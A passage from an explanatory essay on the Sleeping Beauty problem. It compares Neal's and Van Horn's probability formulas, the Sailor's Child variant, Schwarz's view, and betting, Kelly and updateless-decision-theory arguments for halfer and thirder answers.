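When the details are rare enough that q is close to 0, the probability of a match is almost exactly 1/2. With the extra detail, two heads provide two chances to produce Beauty's experience, and the condition "at least once" had not counted the second. The same correction is needed for Neal's subjects who recorded HTT.

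Neal also gave a version without memory loss. An uncle flips a coin for each of two children, one left-handed and the other right-handed. When they turn 20, each learns in a separate room how their own coin landed. If you are the right-handed child and learn that your coin landed heads, four equally likely cases remain, counting which coin is yours. The coins match in two of them, so the probability that they match is 1/2. Handedness alone is enough to give this answer because only one child can fit the description.

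The problem returns when Beauty has few experiences. With one random bit besides the coin, q is 1/2 and the probability of a match is 3/7. With nothing besides the coin, q is 1 and the probability is 1/3 again. This is a much bigger problem for Van Horn than for Neal, who doubted that such cases make sense and made no claims about them. Van Horn's formula is meant to hold for every q, so it implies that an AI that sees only the coin should conclude that two fair coins probably don't match. The same formula gives 1/2 for an AI with identical inputs, which looks reasonable and which many halfers would accept.

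The critic's random waking has its own problem, because it makes Beauty's answer on a heads day depend on what the experimenters would have done on a tails day, although she can always tell the two apart. It gives the right answer, 1/2, in Conitzer's example, since Beauty is certain to see heads if both coins landed heads and has a 1/2 chance of seeing heads if only one did. But if the experimenters let her sleep through any day whose coin shows tails, she sees heads whenever she wakes, whether one coin landed heads or both, and the probability of a match drops to 1/3. Neal's method, with enough detail, gives 1/2 in both versions.

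Another commenter objected to the sharp line between identical and merely similar experiences. Suppose Beauty sees a dot in the exact centre of her view on Monday, and too slightly to the right on Tuesday for her to notice. The shift shouldn't matter. If everything else is the same, however, Van Horn's answer is 1/2 if these count as one experience and 1/3 if they count as two. There is no natural cutoff, since a series of shifts that are each too small to notice can add up to one that anyone would see. Van Horn's model sets a cutoff by assumption, because it takes the list of distinguishable streams to be finite. His reply defended probability theory in general and did not address the dot example.

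"At least once" also fails if the universe is so vast that every possible experience occurs somewhere, perhaps in brains that form by chance. "Someone experiences y" is then certain in advance and can't be evidence for anything. Neal had acknowledged this limit in his paper, and he told the commenter who raised it that any solution would probably not affect the Sleeping Beauty problem. Physicists in 1850 had unsolved puzzles about light, he said, but they were right to think that the answers wouldn't affect which bridges collapse.

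### The Sailor's Child

Neal thought his Sailor's Child problem should end the argument, though he admitted that people typically think this of their own philosophical arguments. In the problem, a sailor has a child with one woman if a coin lands Heads and with each of two women if it lands Tails. Because this could really happen, Neal saw no excuse for doubting that ordinary probability applies to it. For a child deciding whether to pay for a search for a half-sibling, the probability that there is one is 2/3.

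The child's mother strengthens the case because she plays the same part as the Prince. The sailor might not have had a child with her, so she lowers her probability of Heads from 1/2 to 1/3 by ordinary conditioning on the birth, and the child has no reason to disagree with her. In Neal's paper, the child later finds the guidebook and sees that their city comes first. This means the child would have been born however the coin landed, so the probability of Heads returns to 1/2, as it does when Beauty learns that it is Monday.

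The June 2018 critic asked how Neal would remove the word "I" from the child's question. If we give the child a name, we have to say whether it refers to the child of one particular woman, if she has one, or to a randomly chosen child of the sailor. Neal found this absurd, since nobody would ask how a mother chose her child's name before working out the chance of a sibling. He could also answer that the child knows who their mother is, and "her child" was a clear description before the coin was tossed. Beauty has no such description of her waking, only y, which she learns by waking.

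Van Horn took some time to see the connection between the two problems, and he did not accept that they are equivalent. He concluded that the Sailor's Child matches a variant of Sleeping Beauty in which Beauty can't have the same experience on both days, which makes q equal to 0 and the answer exactly 1/3. In this variant, if the coin lands Heads, a second toss also decides whether she wakes on Monday or Tuesday. This doesn't affect his formula, since y still has one chance to occur under Heads. Neal's calculation had convinced him, rather than the Sailor's Child story.

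Neal's explanation of the two chances, together with the Sailor's Child story, persuaded at least one reader of the second post. This reader had gone from thirder to halfer while following the debate, and now became a thirder again "to within epsilon".

### Evidence and belief

Schwarz (2025) argued in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality* that both camps are partly right, because Beauty's evidence on waking supports Heads to degree 1/3, but she should still believe it to degree 1/2.

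His argument for 1/3 resembles Jeff Jo's. He argues that the set-up makes the four combinations of coin and day equally likely, and that being awake rules out Heads on Tuesday. He assumes that ordinary probability applies to statements about what day it is, which Van Horn denies.

Schwarz argues for 1/2 by asking how Beauty should revise her Sunday beliefs to make the new ones as accurate as she can expect. Under Tails she will hold the new beliefs twice, because the experimenters reset her memory. Schwarz averages their accuracy over the two occasions, so Heads and Tails count equally and the best belief in Heads is 1/2. If he added the two scores instead, Tails would count double and the best belief would be 1/3. He rejects adding because it would make people ever more confident of any theory on which they keep splitting into copies, even without relevant evidence.

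Schwarz also thinks that the sort of detail Neal relies on, such as the hum of an air conditioner, is irrelevant. On Sunday, Beauty's probability for Heads, given that she will hear the hum when she wakes on Monday, is still 1/2. Neal would agree with that calculation, but he asks about a hum that she hears at *some* time during the experiment, which has two chances to occur under Tails.

Schwarz doubts that either side has miscalculated. He suspects that they disagree about whether people should match their beliefs to their present evidence alone or also take their earlier beliefs into account. Van Horn can't draw this distinction, because in his system a probability depends only on the information available, and Beauty still has all of Sunday's information when she wakes.

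## Betting, and whether decision theory should settle the matter

Suppose that each time Beauty wakes, the experimenters offer her a bet that wins $2 on Tails and loses $3 on Heads. She should accept, because under Tails she bets twice and wins $4, while under Heads she bets once and loses $3. On average she gains 50 cents per experiment. But if she gives Heads a probability of 1/2 and evaluates one bet at a time, she expects to lose 50 cents per bet and refuses. If she gives Heads a probability of 1/3, she expects to gain 33 cents per bet and accepts.

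Some thirders use bets like this one against halfers. *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?* calls the argument a red herring, because "probability theory is logically prior to decision theory". Cox's theorem and Van Horn's own theorem justify the laws of probability without mentioning decisions, whereas a theory of rational choice needs probabilities. Van Horn concluded that if the correct probability leads Beauty to make a bad bet, her decision theory needs fixing.

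Several readers objected to Van Horn's dismissal of betting arguments. One wrote that "Probability must add up to winning" and asked what odds Beauty should take when q = 1. Another said that her official probability has no use if she has to bet with "likeliness weights" calculated some other way. Even Neal was less dismissive of betting arguments than Van Horn, since they can persuade the many people who share the arguer's ideas about decisions.

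Van Horn replied that standard decision theory fails in odd cases such as Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it predicted that you would leave a second, smaller prize behind. Causal decision theory, which counts only what your act brings about, tells you to take both, and you end up with only the small prize. This is a fair reason for caution about betting arguments, but Van Horn still needs to say how Beauty should bet, and he promised the commenters an answer.

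### The second post's rule

Let h be the payoff of one bet if the coin lands Heads, and t the payoff if it lands Tails, with losses as negative numbers. If Beauty always accepts, her expected total payout is h/2 + t, because she bets twice under Tails.

*Sleeping Beauty Resolved (?) Pt. 2* starts with two simpler rules that both work. The thirder computes h/3 + 2t/3, which always has the same sign as the true figure, h/2 + t, because it is two-thirds of it. The halfer reasons that Beauty will decide the same way on both days, so he counts 2t under Tails and gets the true figure.

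Van Horn's own rule falls between them. A decision rule turns the information Beauty has into an action. If her stream of experiences y occurs on both days, the rule must give the same action twice, and she collects t twice. If the other day's stream is different, the rule could in principle give a different action there, so only one t depends on her present choice. There are three cases:

- The coin lands Heads and y occurs on Monday. The prior probability is p/2 and the payoff is h.
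- The coin lands Tails and y occurs on exactly one day. The prior probability is p(1 − q) and the payoff is t.
- The coin lands Tails and y occurs on both days. The prior probability is pq/2 and the payoff is 2t.

The priors add up to p(3 − q)/2. Dividing by this total gives posteriors of 1/(3 − q), 2(1 − q)/(3 − q) and q/(3 − q), and the expected gain is:

[h + 2(1 − q)t + 2qt] / (3 − q) = (h + 2t)/(3 − q)

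This is the true payout, h/2 + t, multiplied by 2/(3 − q). The multiplier is always positive, so Beauty accepts exactly the bets that are worth accepting, whatever q is. Here is the $2/$3 bet under each way of reckoning:

| Rule | Probability of Heads | Bets counted under Tails | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder, one bet at a time | 1/3 | 1 | $0.33 |
| Halfer, one bet at a time | 1/2 | 1 | −$0.50 |
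| Halfer, both bets together | 1/2 | 2 | $0.50 |
| Thirder, both bets together | 1/3 | 2 | $1.67 |
| Van Horn | 1/(3 − q) | 2 only if y repeats | $0.33 to $0.50 |

The thirder who counts both bets is right to accept this one, but she would also accept bets that lose money on average. She would risk up to $4 under Heads to win $1 under Tails, although the break-even point is $2. A commenter on the first post worried that Van Horn's Beauty would do the same, since she gives Heads a probability of about 1/3 and also knows that she will bet twice under Tails. The commenter withdrew the objection after seeing that the problem disappears if Beauty decides only for days with identical experiences, the rule Van Horn adopted.

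His reasoning seems somewhat inconsistent. In the earlier comments he rejected the thirder's calculation because Beauty "will make the same choice" on both days. A reader replied that if the direction of a fly on the wall does not affect her decision, she will make the same choice whether or not she has noticed the fly. By that reasoning, both bets should still count and her probability should still be 1/2. When he calculates the true payout in the second post, he also assumes that she accepts the bet on both days or neither, yet he counts only one bet when the streams differ.

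The rule still works, largely regardless of whether the two choices are independent, because the value of a whole betting policy is a sum with one term for each stream. Accepting the bet when Beauty experiences y adds p(h/2 + t) to the expected payout, whatever she does on other streams. Dividing that by the probability of her evidence, p(3 − q)/2, gives Van Horn's formula.

### Bets that seem to favour one side

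If a halfer, a thirder and Van Horn's Beauty can all accept the same bets, we can't infer Beauty's probability for Heads from her bets alone. Neal nevertheless described a case that he thought only a thirder would get right.

Each time Beauty wakes, she can send her brother a message recommending how to bet on the coin. He receives only her latest message, after Tuesday. He can take either of two bets. One wins $90 on Tails and loses $100 on Heads, and the other wins $90 on Heads and loses $100 on Tails. Each loses $5 on average, so she should tell him to take neither.

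The thirder assigns probability 1/3 each to Monday with Heads, Monday with Tails, and Tuesday with Tails. On Monday with Tails her message makes no difference, because Tuesday's will replace it. The other two possibilities are equally likely, so she recommends neither bet. A halfer like Lewis assigns the three possibilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Once she sets aside Monday with Tails, Heads is twice as likely as Tails, and the bet on Heads seems to be worth about $27.

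A halfer replied that the probabilities of 1/4 make sense only if a random process selects which of the two Tails wakings counts, and that the selected message then can't also be overwritten. If both wakings happen under Tails, each has probability 1/2, and ignoring Monday still leaves Tuesday with 1/2, the same as Heads.

This reply seems right, though it gives up Lewis's version of the halfer position. Van Horn's three cases also pass the test, for any q. Under Heads, the message always reaches the brother. Under Tails, it always reaches him if y occurs on both days, and half the time if y occurs on only one. Heads with the message delivered and Tails with the message delivered therefore each have probability 1/(3 − q), so Beauty recommends neither bet, even when q = 1 and her probability of Heads is 1/2. Neal's case thus refutes Lewis but doesn't show that the answer is 1/3.

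Something similar happens with Dutch books, sets of bets that a person accepts one by one but that lose money whatever happens. Hitchcock (2004), in *Beauty and the Bets*, offered one as an argument for 1/3. On Sunday, Beauty can bet to win slightly more than $15 on Tails or lose $15 on Heads. At each waking, she can bet to win slightly more than $10 on Heads or lose $10 on Tails. A halfer who takes every bet loses about $5 either way, because on Tails she wakes twice and loses $10 each time. But she accepts the waking bets only if she counts the $10 loss once. If she counts both losses, her expected loss is about $5, so she declines.

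Ben Abramowitz objected that such arguments leave out how much of her wealth Beauty is risking. In *The Sleeping Beauty Problem*, she bets a fraction of her wealth at even odds, on Sunday and at each waking, and the experiment repeats many times. If she cared only about expected value, she would stake everything on Tails each time. Her expected wealth after one experiment would be four times her starting wealth, but she would lose everything the first time the coin landed Heads.

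Abramowitz has her maximise long-run growth instead. Let a be the fraction she stakes on Tails on Sunday and b the fraction at each waking. One experiment with Heads and one with Tails multiply her wealth by:

(1 − a)(1 − b) × (1 + a)(1 + b)²

The maximum is at a = 0 and b = 1/3. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for maximising growth, the stake on a single even-odds bet equals the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A stake of 1/3 therefore corresponds to a probability of 2/3 for Tails, and Abramowitz concludes that Beauty is a thirder. He also proves that no Dutch book can be made against a thirder who accepts only bets she expects to increase her growth rate, and he constructs one against a halfer.

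The optimal stake is correct, but inferring a probability from it assumes that she treats each waking's bet as a single bet. A halfer who knows that her Tails winnings will compound twice maximises ½ log(1 − b) + ½ × 2 log(1 + b), and also stakes 1/3. The Dutch book works against Abramowitz's halfer because she counts the Tails bet only once when deciding, although the experiment applies it twice. Van Horn's rule also gives a stake of 1/3 for every q.

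*Beauty and the Bets*, a March 2024 LessWrong post by Ape in the coat, shares its title with Hitchcock's paper and links to Van Horn's first post. It argues that halfers and thirders agree about expected utility, which is a probability multiplied by a utility. When the extra bet under Tails doubles that side, thirders put the doubling into the probability and halfers put it into the utility.

Ape in the coat thinks the halfer's way is better. Suppose that on Sunday Beauty makes an even-money bet on Heads, to be settled on Wednesday. When a thirder wakes, she thinks Tails is twice as likely as Heads, so it seems she should pay a small fee to cancel the bet. If she did this every time, she would lose the fee for nothing. To avoid this, she has to treat the bet as worth half as much at each Tails waking, which Ape in the coat considers an illegitimate change to the value of a bet already made.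 A commenter objected that thirders have no trouble once they know how the payoffs work. Halfers make the opposite adjustment when bets pay at every waking, so the two sides seem to differ only in how they account for payoffs.

### Deciding without updating

In a comment on Van Horn's first post, Wei Dai proposed that we stop adjusting probabilities altogether. Dai had invented updateless decision theory (UDT). According to LessWrong's page *Updateless Decision Theory*, an agent using UDT should follow the policy that looks best given its prior beliefs. A policy is a complete plan of what to do after each possible observation.

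Under FNC, Neal's rule of conditioning on everything except indexical information, you rule out every world in which nobody has your experiences and then rescale the probabilities of the rest. Dai argued that this step makes no difference to your decisions if your choice has no consequences in the worlds you rule out, and is harmful if it does, for instance because someone in such a world reasons as you do and so makes the same choice.

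Updating doesn't change whether to accept the bet in Van Horn's betting problem. Before updating, the value of accepting on stream y is p(h/2 + t). Updating divides this value by a positive number, which leaves its sign unchanged.

A variant called Technicolor Sleeping Beauty, which *Beauty and the Bets* takes from the philosophical literature, shows the harm. Beauty's room is red on one day and blue on the other, in random order. She may take the $2/$3 bet whenever she wakes, but it now counts at most once per experiment. She loses 50 cents on average if she always accepts and gets nothing if she always refuses. If she accepts only in a red room, she is certain to bet under Tails but has only a 1/2 chance of betting under Heads, so she gains ½ × $2 − ¼ × $3, or 25 cents, on average.

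Suppose that she has no such plan, wakes in a red room and updates. She rules out the world where the coin lands Heads and her only waking is in a blue room. The remaining worlds contribute ½ × $2 − ¼ × $3, so accepting looks profitable. But in the world that she ruled out, she would have reasoned the same way about blue and lost $3. Including that world, which had probability 1/4, brings the total to −50 cents. She could avoid the loss by giving each Tails waking half the credit for the bet, but then she would refuse in both colours and miss the 25 cents. In a discussion of the follow-up post *Should you refuse this bet in Technicolor Sleeping Beauty*, a reader calculated the value of every possible mix of betting in red and blue rooms and found that the two best policies were to always bet in one colour and never in the other.

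Ape in the coat concludes from this, in a point that bears directly on Van Horn's analysis, that if Beauty chose red in advance and then sees red, her probability of Heads should fall from 1/2 to 1/3. If she made no choice, it should stay at 1/2, because she was bound to see one colour or the other. The same applies to a rare sequence of coin tosses or any other rare detail of her day. Some rare event always happens, so she may update only on one she picked out beforehand.

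The bets support this as advice about policies, since accepting a bet only on one rare event chosen in advance makes money, while accepting on every rare event loses it. But the bets don't show that two Beauties who see the same red room must disagree about the coin because one of them had planned to bet on red. A Beauty who assigns Heads a probability of 1/3 whichever colour she sees can also follow the winning policy if she chooses it beforehand.

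Dai's proposal also leaves the original question unanswered. A commenter pointed out that Van Horn wanted an account of probability that didn't depend on decision theory, and that the lack of a good one might be a reason to doubt that there is a fact to find. The later post *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* separates the question of how likely Heads is given what you observe from the question of which quantity you should maximise, and UDT answers only the second.

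### What Beauty cares about

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) had already argued that probability is "the wrong tool" for these problems and tried to do without the disputed probabilities. In his version, Beauty can buy a coupon each time she wakes, and each coupon pays £1 if the coin landed Tails. The most she should pay for a coupon depends on how she values the people she might be.

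If she adds up the gains of her Monday and Tuesday selves, or wants the money for some cause they share, her expected gain at a price of x is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x, or 1 − 3x/2, so she should pay up to £2/3. If she cares about their average gain, the extra waking under Tails adds nothing. Her expected gain is then ½(1 − x) − ½x, or ½ − x, so she should pay no more than £1/2. She bets like a thirder when she adds the gains and like a halfer when she averages them, although both calculations use only the ordinary probability of 1/2 for a fair coin. A selfish Beauty could do either, depending on which later selves she regards as herself.

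You can't infer her decision theory from her price either. An evidential decision theorist treats her own choice as evidence of what her other self will choose, so she counts both bets. Armstrong notes that if she follows SSA, she will generally act like a causal decision theorist who follows SIA. A reader of *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* found that FNC gives correct decisions if you decide for all your identical copies and for nobody else. Van Horn had already paired FNC with the same rule in his second post.

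In that 2018 post Armstrong still held that anthropic probability was not a coherent concept. He changed his mind in *Anthropic probabilities* (2019). Imagine creating, over and over, either a small universe with one copy of you or a large one with many. Armstrong distinguishes three questions, each with a definite answer:

- What proportion of your versions are in large universes? SIA answers this.
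- Among universes that contain a version of you, what proportion are large? SSA answers this.
- Among universes that contain an exact copy of you, what proportion are large? FNC answers this.

On this view, a decision problem has one answer because it specifies which question matters. Applied to Beauty, the view treats 1/(3 − q) as the frequency of Heads among all experiments in which y occurs at least once. Halfers and thirders can both accept that figure and still deny that it answers the question the experimenters ask her.

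### Evidence in a vast universe

Payoffs matter even more in Van Horn's reply to the objection that people using FNC can't learn from evidence in a universe so vast that every possible experience occurs somewhere. A reader of Armstrong's 2018 post thought the result would be worse than ignorance, because anyone using FNC would soon become convinced that the universe is endless random noise in which brains form by chance, since that is the simplest hypothesis that makes their experiences certain.

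Neal noted that the problem arises only in a universe much larger than the part we can see with telescopes, and he didn't expect it to affect Sleeping Beauty. Van Horn thought his treatment of bets could help.

He imagined N experimenters scattered through the universe, each trying to decide between hypotheses A and B. One of them gets data d and has other experiences y. If N is large enough, someone almost certainly has that combination under either hypothesis, so the experimenter's probabilities barely move. But if d is nine times as likely under A as under B, then about nine times as many experimenters have both d and y under A. If the experimenter multiplies each payoff by the number of people making the same decision, the payoffs under A get nine times the weight. N cancels, and the experimenter makes the same choice as someone alone in the universe who had updated on d in the usual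 way.

Neal found this interesting but noted that it requires the experimenter to care equally about everyone in the same position, with no special concern for whichever of them is "you". "It seems odd that morality should have anything to do with probability," he wrote, "but maybe it does".

The reply justifies the experimenter's choices but not their beliefs. An experimenter who began with even odds would bet at nine to one on A, yet must still say that the hypotheses are about equally likely, however much data comes in. The reader who had raised the objection foresaw this, granting that the decisions might be correct but complaining that the theory threw out "the entire concept of probability".
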